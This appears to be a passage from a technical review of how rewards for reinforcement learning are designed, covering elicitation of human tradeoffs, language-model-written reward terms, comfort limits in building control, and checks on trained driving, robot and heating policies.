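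Shi and Knox propose a process that covers the whole design of a reward, starting with what it should measure. The designer first lists the task's objectives and keeps asking why each one matters until the answers reach more basic goals. Each goal then needs something measurable to represent it. Their driving example goes like this:

| First objective | Underlying goal | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
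| Avoid traffic and construction | Less time | Trip duration |
| Avoid tolls, save fuel | Lower cost | Trip cost |
| Drive safely | Fewer collisions | Peak acceleration or jerk |
| Drive smoothly | Less discomfort | Passenger satisfaction |

A reward that measures collisions by peak acceleration could treat hitting a pedestrian much like braking for one, and no choice of weights would separate the two. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s, the impact slows the car by only about 0.5 m/s. Over a tenth of a second, that is a deceleration of about 5 m/s², no more than hard braking. Shi and Knox recommend using several measurements when a policy could exploit a single one.

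Next, in *Choosing the reward terms*, the designer draws a graph with arrows from causes to effects and gives each measurement a cost. A measurement counts as covered if the reward includes it, or if it has causes in the graph and the reward covers all of them. An algorithm then finds the lowest-cost set of terms that covers everything the designer wants. For example, if braking and cornering fully determined discomfort, the reward could use measurements of those two instead of passenger surveys.

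The graph can't contain loops, so when two measurements affect each other, the designer has to delete one of the arrows between them. Shi and Knox give the example of trip time and collisions, and they keep the arrow from trip time to collisions. If no other arrow led to collisions, the algorithm would treat them as covered by the trip time term and leave them out of the reward. A realistic graph would include other causes of collisions, such as following distance, but someone should still check which measurements the algorithm drops.

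*Fitting the weights* uses questions like the ones about braking. The process starts with every combination of weights between 0 and 1. It generates a pair of outcomes that splits this region through the middle, with the weights that favor each outcome on opposite sides. The person's answer rules out one side, and the next question splits what remains in the same way. Some weights remain whichever option the person picks, so the answers can never contradict each other. Shi and Knox call the result a conflict-free region.

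The number of questions grows as $O(n\log(nR/\epsilon))$, where $n$ is the number of reward terms, $R$ is the size of the starting region and $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error. With $R = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and base-2 logarithms, $n\log(nR/\epsilon)$ is about 25 for three terms and 77 for eight. These figures leave out a constant factor, so the actual number of questions could be several times larger or smaller. Shi and Knox report no experiments or user study.

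A conflict-free region can still be wrong. Suppose avoiding a hard brake is really worth 30 seconds to the passenger, but they mistakenly pick the smooth trip in the first question. That answer rules out everything below 40 seconds. All the later answers will favour the fast trip, so the range will shrink to a precise but wrong value just above 40 seconds. If each answer is right 95% of the time, the chance of getting 25 right in a row is only 28%. When the answers keep narrowing the range toward an old boundary, it makes sense to repeat the question that set it.

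### Asking about what earlier teaching left unclear

A robot that has already learned from demonstrations may need to ask fewer questions. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from the observation that people can't attend to everything at once. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee might keep the cup well away from a laptop but forget about the person sitting nearby.

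Their method sorts the features of a task into those that the demonstrations made clear, those they left unclear and those that don't matter. It keeps the weights learned for the clear features, discards what the demonstrations implied about the unclear ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights close to zero. It then picks the question whose answer should reduce the remaining uncertainty most, so the two options usually differ in the unclear features.

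Merker and colleagues simulated a robot arm carrying a utensil or a cup of coffee, with 20 combinations of unclear features. After five questions, their method's reward scores were 13.0% higher on average than those of a standard way of choosing questions, and after ten they were 11.3% higher. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in a case where the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

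In a user study, 12 people answered ten questions for each of two tasks under four conditions. Choosing questions this way improved the learned reward, as did telling people which feature the robot was uncertain about, and doing both worked best. However, the researchers had already chosen the tradeoff. Participants heard the four objectives and watched three examples of good behaviour before they answered, so the study measured how well they could convey that tradeoff, not which tradeoff they wanted. The researchers also supplied the correct list of unclear features, which a real robot would have to work out.

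Questions about a single feature don't reveal the exchange rate between features. If a person compares two paths only by their distance from a laptop, the answer shows that they want the robot to keep away from the laptop, but not how close the robot may come to a person to avoid it. In the simulations with one unclear feature, explanations helped at first, but performance later declined because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the others. One participant wasn't "sure how much to prioritize [the feature] over the other factors". A question about a tradeoff has to change at least two things at once. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues allow at most two, to keep the comparison manageable.

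### When the language model fills in the answer

Merker and colleagues' method uses GPT-5.2 to decide which features don't matter. The prompt tells the model to mark a feature as irrelevant if its importance is unclear, and the method then pulls that feature's weight towards zero. This is harmless when the feature is the distance to a banana, but the same rule could discard a feature that only a few people care about.

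*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model a larger role. (IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations.) A person moves a robot arm along a path and says "Stay away", without specifying from what. GPT-5 compares the path with the shortest route and suggests a fuller instruction, such as staying away from the laptop. GPT-4o then lists which of the 19 numbers describing the scene matter for that instruction. Training penalizes the reward model if its output changes when the other numbers change.

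The method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than one that used language without this filtering. In a test with one preference at a time, GPT-5's suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. The table shows how accurately GPT-4o then identified the relevant parts of the scene.

| Instruction | Selected parts that were relevant | Relevant parts selected |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 53% | 91% |
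| Clarified by GPT-5 | 71% | 88% |
| Clear from the start | 79% | 100% |

Clarification removed many irrelevant parts but didn't recover the relevant ones that GPT-4o had missed. Only a clear instruction from the person avoided these omissions completely. Omissions are the more serious error, because the reward may then ignore something the person cares about. The penalty is soft, so demonstrations can still override a wrong choice, and it worked better than deleting the unselected numbers.

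This puts the model's judgement back into the reward whenever the demonstrations fit several meanings and nobody checks which one the model picked. If the demonstrated path avoids both a laptop and a person, the model is guessing when it decides that the laptop is what matters. The robot could show the user two new paths, one that passes close to the laptop and one that passes close to the person, and ask which is better. The model would then suggest possible meanings, and the user would choose between them.

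*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) raises the same problem with corrections. After someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model adds a feature for the laptop, extends it to all electronics and removes a feature for a bowl. Demonstrations still set the weights, but all electronics share one weight, so a robot might go as far out of its way to protect a calculator as a laptop. The bowl's owner may also disagree that the bowl no longer matters. Both changes would be easy to confirm with a question.

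Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave the model the largest role in the insulin and traffic tests, where Gemini both chose the features and answered the questions. This is convenient for testing a method. If a team builds a real reward this way, though, the written description is the only human choice left, and the model decides every tradeoff the description leaves open.

### Whose answer counts

A passenger can reasonably decide how much time to give up for a smoother ride, but other tradeoffs affect people outside the car. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a system that infers a passenger's weights from emotion scores, assuming the passenger prefers the drive with the higher average score. The passenger doesn't have to answer questions, but if the car frightens a pedestrian without upsetting the passenger, the fright has no effect on the weights.

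*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) describes a dialogue system that learns a separate reward for each person. The user judges an agent's behavior in a few examples and explains each judgment. A language model guesses which features the user relied on, suggests others to consider and asks about examples it is unsure how to judge. It then scores the agent's behavior based on the conversation, and these scores serve as the reward.

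In one study, 21 people judged whether a simulated farm worker behaved respectfully. Their agreement was only 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A small neural network trained on everyone's labels had 21 times as much data as the networks trained for each person, but it predicted individual judgements no better than chance, so a single reward for "respectful" behaviour would have represented almost nobody.

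In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in unavoidable crashes. They agreed somewhat more (0.46), and a pooled network was 77% accurate, compared with 79% for individual ones. Eight people considered the number of deaths, and eight considered whether pedestrians were obeying traffic rules. Some also put passengers' safety ahead of other road users'. All nine came from one university and judged the crashes as onlookers, so the study can't show how much real passengers, pedestrians and operators would disagree.

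Pooling everyone's answers doesn't settle such disagreements fairly, because the result depends on who took part. Suppose 90 passengers would each delay the car by 1 second to spare a pedestrian 1 second of waiting, while 10 pedestrians want the car to accept a 5-second delay for the same saving. The average is 1.4 seconds, but it would be 3 if the two groups counted equally. A company that surveys its customers therefore weights the result towards passengers. Keeping the groups' answers separate makes the disagreement visible, and a social welfare function can then combine the answers openly. Blair and colleagues leave open how to combine individual rewards fairly and what to do when individual and group values conflict.

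Operators complicate this further, because delays cost them money and they usually write the questions. It seems reasonable to let passengers choose their own balance of time and comfort, within limits on risk to others that neither passengers nor operators can change. Pedestrians should have a say in those limits. Most people are sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians, so a survey could also ask each person to answer as both.

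### Effort, mistakes and framing

People in the two dialogue studies took 12 to 14 minutes to judge 50 scenes, or about 15 seconds each. At that pace, 25 questions would take about 6 minutes and 77 would take about 19. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used 1,000 to 2,000 simulated answers per reward in their main tests, which would take one person more than four hours at the same pace. They have not yet tested their method with human answers, and they doubt whether people can always make sense of imagined outcomes that may be physically impossible.

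A choice between two options provides at most one bit of information. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024), people watched one robot movement and said how to improve it, for example by moving farther from the stove. This was 11.3% more time-efficient than choosing between pairs, and people rated the results 23.9% higher. But "farther" doesn't specify how much of another goal the person would give up for the extra distance, so this kind of feedback may work best for finding out what matters before asking about tradeoffs.

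The most informative questions also tend to be the hardest to answer. Under a common model, the chance that a person picks the better option is $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is how much better it is. The chance is 88% when $\Delta$ is 2, but only 55% when it is 0.2. As the range of possible weights narrows, the two options become nearly equal in value to the person answering, and the answers become close to random. It is then better to stop and report a range than to keep halving it.

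Some answers change because the person has changed their mind. In the study of respect, 7 of the 21 participants chose to go back and explain their first examples again. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, argue that in unfamiliar situations, people often construct preferences instead of recalling ones they already have. If so, someone who chose a tradeoff in five minutes before their first ride may later want a different one, so it would be sensible to ask again after a few weeks of use.

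The questions can also influence the answers. Several participants in the respect study revised their definitions after reading the language model's suggestions. Blair and colleagues treat this as useful reflection. They report that the full dialogue predicted people's later judgements better than their first explanations alone did, by 9 percentage points for respect and 12 for crashes. But people made those judgements after seeing the suggestions, so some of the improvement may have come from participants adopting the model's ideas. Giving different people different suggestions would show how much the model influences them.

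The same check works for simple choices. Researchers could ask half of their respondents whether they would accept three hard brakes to save 2 minutes, and the other half whether they would travel 2 minutes longer to avoid three hard brakes. They should also vary which trip comes first. If answers to one wording imply that a hard brake is as bad as 50 extra seconds of travel, and answers to the other imply 90, the survey supports a range of 50 to 90 seconds, and someone still has to choose a number within it.

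## Enforcing the chosen tradeoff and checking the result

Suppose passengers have decided that avoiding a hard brake is worth a 90-second delay, or residents have agreed that their home should stay above 19 °C. Someone still has to make the trained policy reflect that decision. They can write it into the prompt, search for weights that produce the outcome they want, impose it as a limit, or set the numbers without the language model.

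### Precise wording

Changing the prompt's wording is the easiest method to try, because it needs no extra code and anyone can read the result. It works best for target values. When DrEureka's prompt gave a torso height of 0.34 metres, GPT-4 copied the number into the reward. Instructions about balance are less reliable. Telling the health-call system to avoid side effects barely reduced them, and Gemini wrote a reward that ranked outcomes quite differently even when given a very detailed description of an insulin tradeoff. It therefore makes sense to state the exchange rate in the prompt ("one hard brake counts the same as 90 seconds of travel") and then calculate the rate from the code that comes back.

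A more explicit objective changes behaviour further, but it can also do more damage. In *Drive As You Like*, Fan, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a driving planner towards a conservative style with two kinds of reward. The explicit reward favoured low speed and gentle acceleration, while the vaguer one mixed these with broader goals such as safety, smoothness and efficiency. Both were predefined formulas, so the experiment tests the effect of an objective's precision, not how well a language model interprets a prompt. The planning score comes from the nuPlan driving benchmark and runs from 0 to 100.

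| Reward | Training passes | Average speed | Planning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0 | 5.02 | 93.3 |
| Explicit | 3 | 4.68 | 91.4 |
| Explicit | 20 | 4.06 | 62.1 |
| Vague | 3 | 4.96 | 92.7 |
| Vague | 20 | 4.94 | 78.6 |

After 20 passes, the explicit reward had cut speed by 19% and the vague one by less than 2%. The score still fell by almost 15 points under the vague reward, so slow driving can't explain all of the loss, and some probably came from the fine-tuning itself. After only three passes, the explicit reward had produced slower driving than the vague one ever did, with a higher score than the vague one had after 20, so the length of training was also part of the tradeoff.

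Some requests can't be expressed in an ordinary reward, however well they are worded, because such a reward usually depends only on the current situation and action. For example, a reward can't favour cleaning the kitchen before the bathroom if the robot's data don't record which room it cleaned last. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) have a language model write two rewards, one for choosing the next subtask and one for how to carry it out. They prove that this structure can express more than a single reward can. For a simple request about order, adding the last room cleaned to the robot's data would also work.

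### Numerical targets and a search for weights

A team can specify the results it wants, instead of describing a balance, and let a program search for weights that deliver them. *ERFSL* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests this on a simulated task in which vehicles collect data underwater. Each requirement is numerical, such as zero safety violations. GPT-4o writes one reward term per requirement, and a separate prompt checks the code for each term. GPT-4o then proposes five sets of weights. After training, another prompt summarizes the logs, and GPT-4o decides which weights to raise or lower and by how much.

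To test the search, Xie and colleagues made the weight on energy use 500 times too large. Over five repeats, the search took an average of 5.2 rounds to meet the requirements. It took 6.4 without the log summaries and 8.6 with the smaller GPT-4o mini. If each round trains all five candidates, 5.2 rounds means about 26 training runs. Halving a weight about nine times undoes a factor of 500, so the correction is simple once the search has found the faulty weight. Having one term per requirement probably makes that weight easier to find, because a missed requirement can be traced to its own term.

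Numerical requirements still leave part of the tradeoff open. If the limits are 100 units of energy and no collisions, a vehicle can meet them by using 99 units and finishing quickly, or by using 60 and taking twice as long. The team also has to specify what to optimize once every limit is met, as the user of the health-call system does by picking a social welfare function.

A goal stated in words leaves more of the choice to the model. In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3 tune the reward weights for a racing game, where the aim was fast laps without leaving the track. The model was given only its earlier weights and a summary of the results. The share of successful laps rose from 12.4% to 73.6% after one revision and 80.4% after five. After the fifth revision, the car still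 left the track in 14.8% of attempts, and the goal didn't specify whether it should slow down to reduce that rate.

A human expert who received the same summaries reached 93.6% on the fourth revision but fell to 26.0% on the fifth, so a search should keep its best result rather than its latest.

### How a weight sets the temperature

Heating and cooling a building involves a tradeoff between energy and comfort that is easy to measure. In Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, the reward for a building with eight zones is

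$$r = -\omega\,\lambda_E P - (1-\omega)\,\lambda_T \sum_{i=1}^{8} c(T_i)$$

Here $P$ is the power used, $c(T_i)$ is how many degrees zone $i$ is outside 20–26 °C, and $\lambda_E$ and $\lambda_T$ convert the two to similar scales. The weight $\omega$ runs from 0 (only comfort counts) to 1 (only energy counts).

A simpler example shows how a weight turns into a temperature. Take a house whose electric heaters need 0.2 kW for every degree above the outdoor temperature, on a day when it is 0 °C outside. The target is 20 °C, the customary winter setting according to Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*. Each hour, the reward subtracts the energy used and a weight $w$ times the square of the shortfall:

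$$R = -0.2\,T - w\,(20 - T)^2$$

The reward is highest at $T = 20 - 0.1/w$.

| Weight *w* | Chosen temperature | Energy per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 15 °C | 72 kWh |
| 0.05 | 18 °C | 86 kWh |
| 0.1 | 19 °C | 91 kWh |
| 0.2 | 19.5 °C | 94 kWh |
| 1 | 19.9 °C | 96 kWh |

A weight of 0.1 gives 19 °C in this house, but only 18 °C in a draughty one that needs 0.4 kW per degree. The result also depends on the shape of the penalty. If the penalty grows in proportion to the shortfall, as in Ziadi and colleagues' reward, the heating in the example house stays off at any weight below 0.2, because each degree of warming would add more to the energy term than it would take off the comfort penalty. Once the weight is above 0.2, the house warms all the way to 20 °C rather than settling at a temperature in between.

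*Building2Building* (2026), a benchmark for building control, describes the same difficulty across thousands of simulated environments. Performance is highly sensitive to the weights, which depend on the building, and people often tune them by hand. The benchmark rescales energy and comfort using a baseline controller's results in each type of building, so that one weight can express roughly the same tradeoff in every type.

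People set the weights in all these examples, mostly by trial and error. A few of the examples state the exchange rate explicitly. *Reinforcement Learning-based Thermal Comfort Control for Vehicle Cabins* (2017) explains that its weight makes a 1% improvement in comfort worth 300 watts. A driver or a car maker could dispute that figure without reading any code.

### When a language model writes the building reward

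Published examples of language models writing these rewards are rarer. *DCoPilot* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-3.5-Turbo to write rewards for cooling data centres. In one example, the reward falls by 0.2 points for each degree away from the operator's target temperature and by 0.5 points for every 100,000 units of power. If power is in watts, a one-degree deviation lowers the reward as much as 40 kW of power use. The operator's request to minimize power while maintaining the temperature doesn't include this exchange rate, so the rate is a silent default unless another part of the prompt supplied it.

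In *OccuReward*, Zaregarizi and Yavari (2026) asked Gemini 1.5 Flash for a reward based only on energy goals in five simulated homes. They then estimated the comfort of four groups of people on a scale from 0 to 1. Elderly women scored 0.12 and young men 0.85. When the next prompt included each group's score, Gemini put a weight of 0.15 on equal comfort. Elderly women's score rose to 0.80, and every other group reached 1.

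The first result doesn't show that Gemini undervalues elderly women, because Zaregarizi and Yavari had given it no information about the occupants and had fixed the weight on equality at zero. Energy costs also fell by 3% after the change, but with five training runs per version, the drop could easily be due to chance.

The four groups' preferred temperature ranges also overlap between 23.6 and 23.8 °C, so a controller that could keep the temperature within that range would satisfy all of them. Zaregarizi and Yavari point out that the simulated cooling system may not be powerful enough to do so.

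### Comfort as a limit

A limit specifies the outcome directly. "At least 19 °C" means the same temperature in a draughty house as in a well-insulated one, provided the heaters can reach it. In reinforcement learning, a common way to impose a limit is to adjust the weight on discomfort automatically during training, raising it while discomfort exceeds the limit and lowering it when discomfort is below the limit.

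*Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, November 2026) compares limits on discomfort with fixed weights in a simulated Brussels house with a heat pump. It tests two reinforcement learning algorithms, SAC and DDPG, and model predictive control (MPC), which plans ahead with a model of the building. Each controller ran with twelve fixed weights, from 0.02 to 2, and separately with a limit of zero discomfort. Discomfort is measured in *Kelvin-hours*, where one Kelvin-hour is an hour spent one degree outside the comfort range. The figures below are averages over 14-day tests.

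| Controller | Energy, weight of 2 | Energy, limit | Discomfort, weight of 2 | Discomfort, limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | 2.16 kWh/m² | 2.30 kWh/m² | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| SAC | 2.11 kWh/m² | 2.81 kWh/m² | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| DDPG | 2.13 kWh/m² | 2.76 kWh/m² | 14.3 | 12.7 |

The limit reduced discomfort but raised energy use by 7% with MPC and about 30% with reinforcement learning. At the lowest weights, the controllers didn't heat the house at all, and discomfort reached 2,390 kelvin-hours.

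No controller met the limit, because a test can start outside the comfort range and the house has no cooling. With SAC and DDPG, training therefore kept raising the weight on discomfort until it reached the researchers' cap of 100, so the limit acted as a very large weight. For MPC, the researchers also implemented the limit as a large weight, set to 1,000.

In this 192 m² house, a weight of 0.1 makes one Kelvin-hour worth 0.4 kWh, a weight of 2 makes it worth 8 kWh, and a weight of 100 makes it worth 400 kWh. With SAC and the limit, the house used about 540 kWh over the two weeks. Few residents would use 400 kWh, about three-quarters of that total, to avoid one hour at one degree too cold.

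This is the main argument against a strict limit that the system can't always meet. A weight lets people accept a small shortfall when avoiding it would use a lot of energy, but the same weight can produce a different outcome in another building or another winter. A limit is easier to state and check, and suits goals that people don't want to trade away. A limit of zero crashes would cause the same problem for a car as zero discomfort does for a house, and the car might not move at all. Allowing one crash per some number of kilometres would let the weight settle, although someone would have to choose the number.

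Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, offer a compromise. The resident sets an average amount of discomfort in advance, and the controller keeps an account. At each step $t$, it updates a balance $\eta$ from the budget $\alpha$ and the actual discomfort $v$:

$$\eta(t) = \eta(t-1) + K\,(\alpha - v(t))$$

The constant $K$ sets how strongly the controller reacts. A positive balance lets it widen the temperature range and save energy, and exceeding the budget makes it narrow the range again. In one simulation with a discomfort budget of 0.005 Kelvin-hours per 15-minute step, the controller used 31.9% less energy than the building's standard controller, with 36.2% less discomfort. In three six-day tests in an occupied home, average discomfort stayed close to or below the budget.

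That budget comes to about half a Kelvin-hour a day, which could mean half an hour at one degree too cold or six minutes at five degrees too cold. Shi and Jones therefore let the user limit how far the range can widen, for example to one degree. The method relies on MPC, so a team using a learned policy would need to impose the budget during training or add a similar controller around the policy.

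### Taking the numbers out of the model's hands

If people have already answered questions about hard brakes and travel time, the simplest option is to keep the language model's reward terms and replace its weights with ones based on those answers. Fan and colleagues restrict the model further by having it read a request such as "I am running late for work" and pick one of four driving styles, each with a predefined reward. The three models tested chose the intended style about 97% of the time. With this method, the model doesn't set any weights, but passengers can choose only among the four predefined tradeoffs.

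In *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion*, Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (September 2026) let the language model propose the structure of a formula but none of its thresholds. Their method for training a simulated four-legged robot has four steps.

1. GPT-5.5 or Qwen 3.6 writes rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how measurements behave over time. One rule might require the torso's tilt to stay below $\phi_{\max}$, with no value for $\phi_{\max}$.
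2. Expert motion supplies the values. The researchers recorded 50 runs for each of three speed ranges, and set each threshold near the upper or lower end of what the experts did.
3. The program discards any rule that the experts broke more than half the time.
4. The remaining rules become a reward, based on how comfortably the robot satisfies each one or how badly it breaks it.

This makes every threshold traceable to data, but it also copies the experts' tradeoff. If they tilted far forward when running fast, the reward won't penalize that much tilt. The experts here were controllers specialized for each speed range, so their behavior came from whatever objective someone had used to build them. The threshold also depends on the chosen percentile. If the experts' tilt was below 8 degrees in 90% of the recording and below 12 degrees in 99%, either number could become the threshold.

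The final reward adds up three weighted scores, for safety, foot pattern and following the speed command. The expert recordings don't set these weights, so a person who cares how much safety the robot gives up for speed would still have to choose them.

Removing the numbers didn't consistently improve the results. When the prompt specified a gait for each speed range, the robot trained on Qwen's rules held its speed and stayed upright at all nine test speeds, but used the wrong gait at the five lowest. The robot trained on GPT-5.5's rules used the right gait at those five speeds but missed the three highest speed targets. A third robot, trained on reward code GPT-5.5 wrote directly, never completed a run at the three highest speeds. Rules written by people succeeded at all nine speeds.

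When the prompt left the gait open, however, the directly written code worked at every speed. It also used less energy per distance than either model's rules at speeds up to 1.6 m/s. The method's main advantage is therefore that people can see where each threshold came from.

### Checking the trained policy

Whichever method a team uses, it should train with several random seeds. If five out of five runs meet a limit, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. With twenty out of twenty, that figure falls to 14%. These runs only measure how reliably retraining meets the limit, so the particular policy that goes into the car or the building also needs thorough testing.

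Changing the learning algorithm can matter more than changing the seed. Ziadi and colleagues trained two algorithms on their building reward. PPO used 2.4% less energy than a rule-based controller and left at least one zone outside the comfort range 15.4% of the time. SAC used 27.6% less energy, but at least one zone was outside the range 37.8% of the time. Unless the two policies happened to earn equal total rewards, at least one failed to maximize the reward. Liebeskind and colleagues tuned each algorithm separately for every weight, and at the largest weight all three used nearly the same energy.

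The team should then measure each good separately, because a total can hide a loss in one of them. With Fan and colleagues' conservative style, the car drove more slowly than with the original planner but collided in 18 of 2,000 test scenes (0.90%), compared with 17 (0.85%), so the slower style showed no safety benefit in this test. Averages across people can mislead too. Under SAC, the most crowded zone in Ziadi and colleagues' building had more than twice the discomfort of a typical zone.

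A mathematical guarantee doesn't replace these measurements. Ziadi and colleagues' PPO policy passed a formal safety check with a margin of 2 °C but still often left the comfort range. The theorem behind the check requires every recorded temperature to be about 1 °C inside the range, which can't have been true of the year they measured the discomfort.

Showing that a harm is rare takes a long test. A team needs about 6,000 km without a crash to show with 95% confidence that a car crashes less than once every 2,000 km, roughly the rate implied for a drunk teenage driver. At the same confidence level, a hundred crash-free drives of 1 km each rule out only rates above about one crash every 33 km.

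Next, the team should recalculate the exchange rate from the final code, including the discount and the rules for ending an episode, and compare it with the rate people chose. The team can also estimate the rate from the controller's behaviour by training again with a slightly higher and a slightly lower weight. In Liebeskind and colleagues' house, a weight of 2 makes a Kelvin-hour worth 8 kWh. As the weight approached 2, the controllers used up to 6.5 kWh more for each Kelvin-hour they avoided, reasonably close to 8. If the two estimates are far apart, the policy probably hasn't learned the tradeoff in its reward.

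All of this needs *repeating when the model, prompt or simulator changes*. Cardenoso and Caarls found that low-cost models can produce rewards that perform as well as those of larger ones. That gives teams a good reason to switch, but equal performance doesn't guarantee the same tradeoff. A new prompt can also reverse a comparison between models. In the quadruped study, when the prompt didn't specify a gait, GPT-5.5's rules worked at every speed and Qwen's failed at 1.6 m/s and above. When the prompt specified gaits, Qwen's rules worked at every speed and GPT-5.5's failed at the three highest.

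A change to the simulator can alter the tradeoff without anyone editing the reward. If an update to the motorway simulator lets a car continue after a collision, the generated reward loses most of its crash penalty, because almost all of that penalty came from ending the drive.
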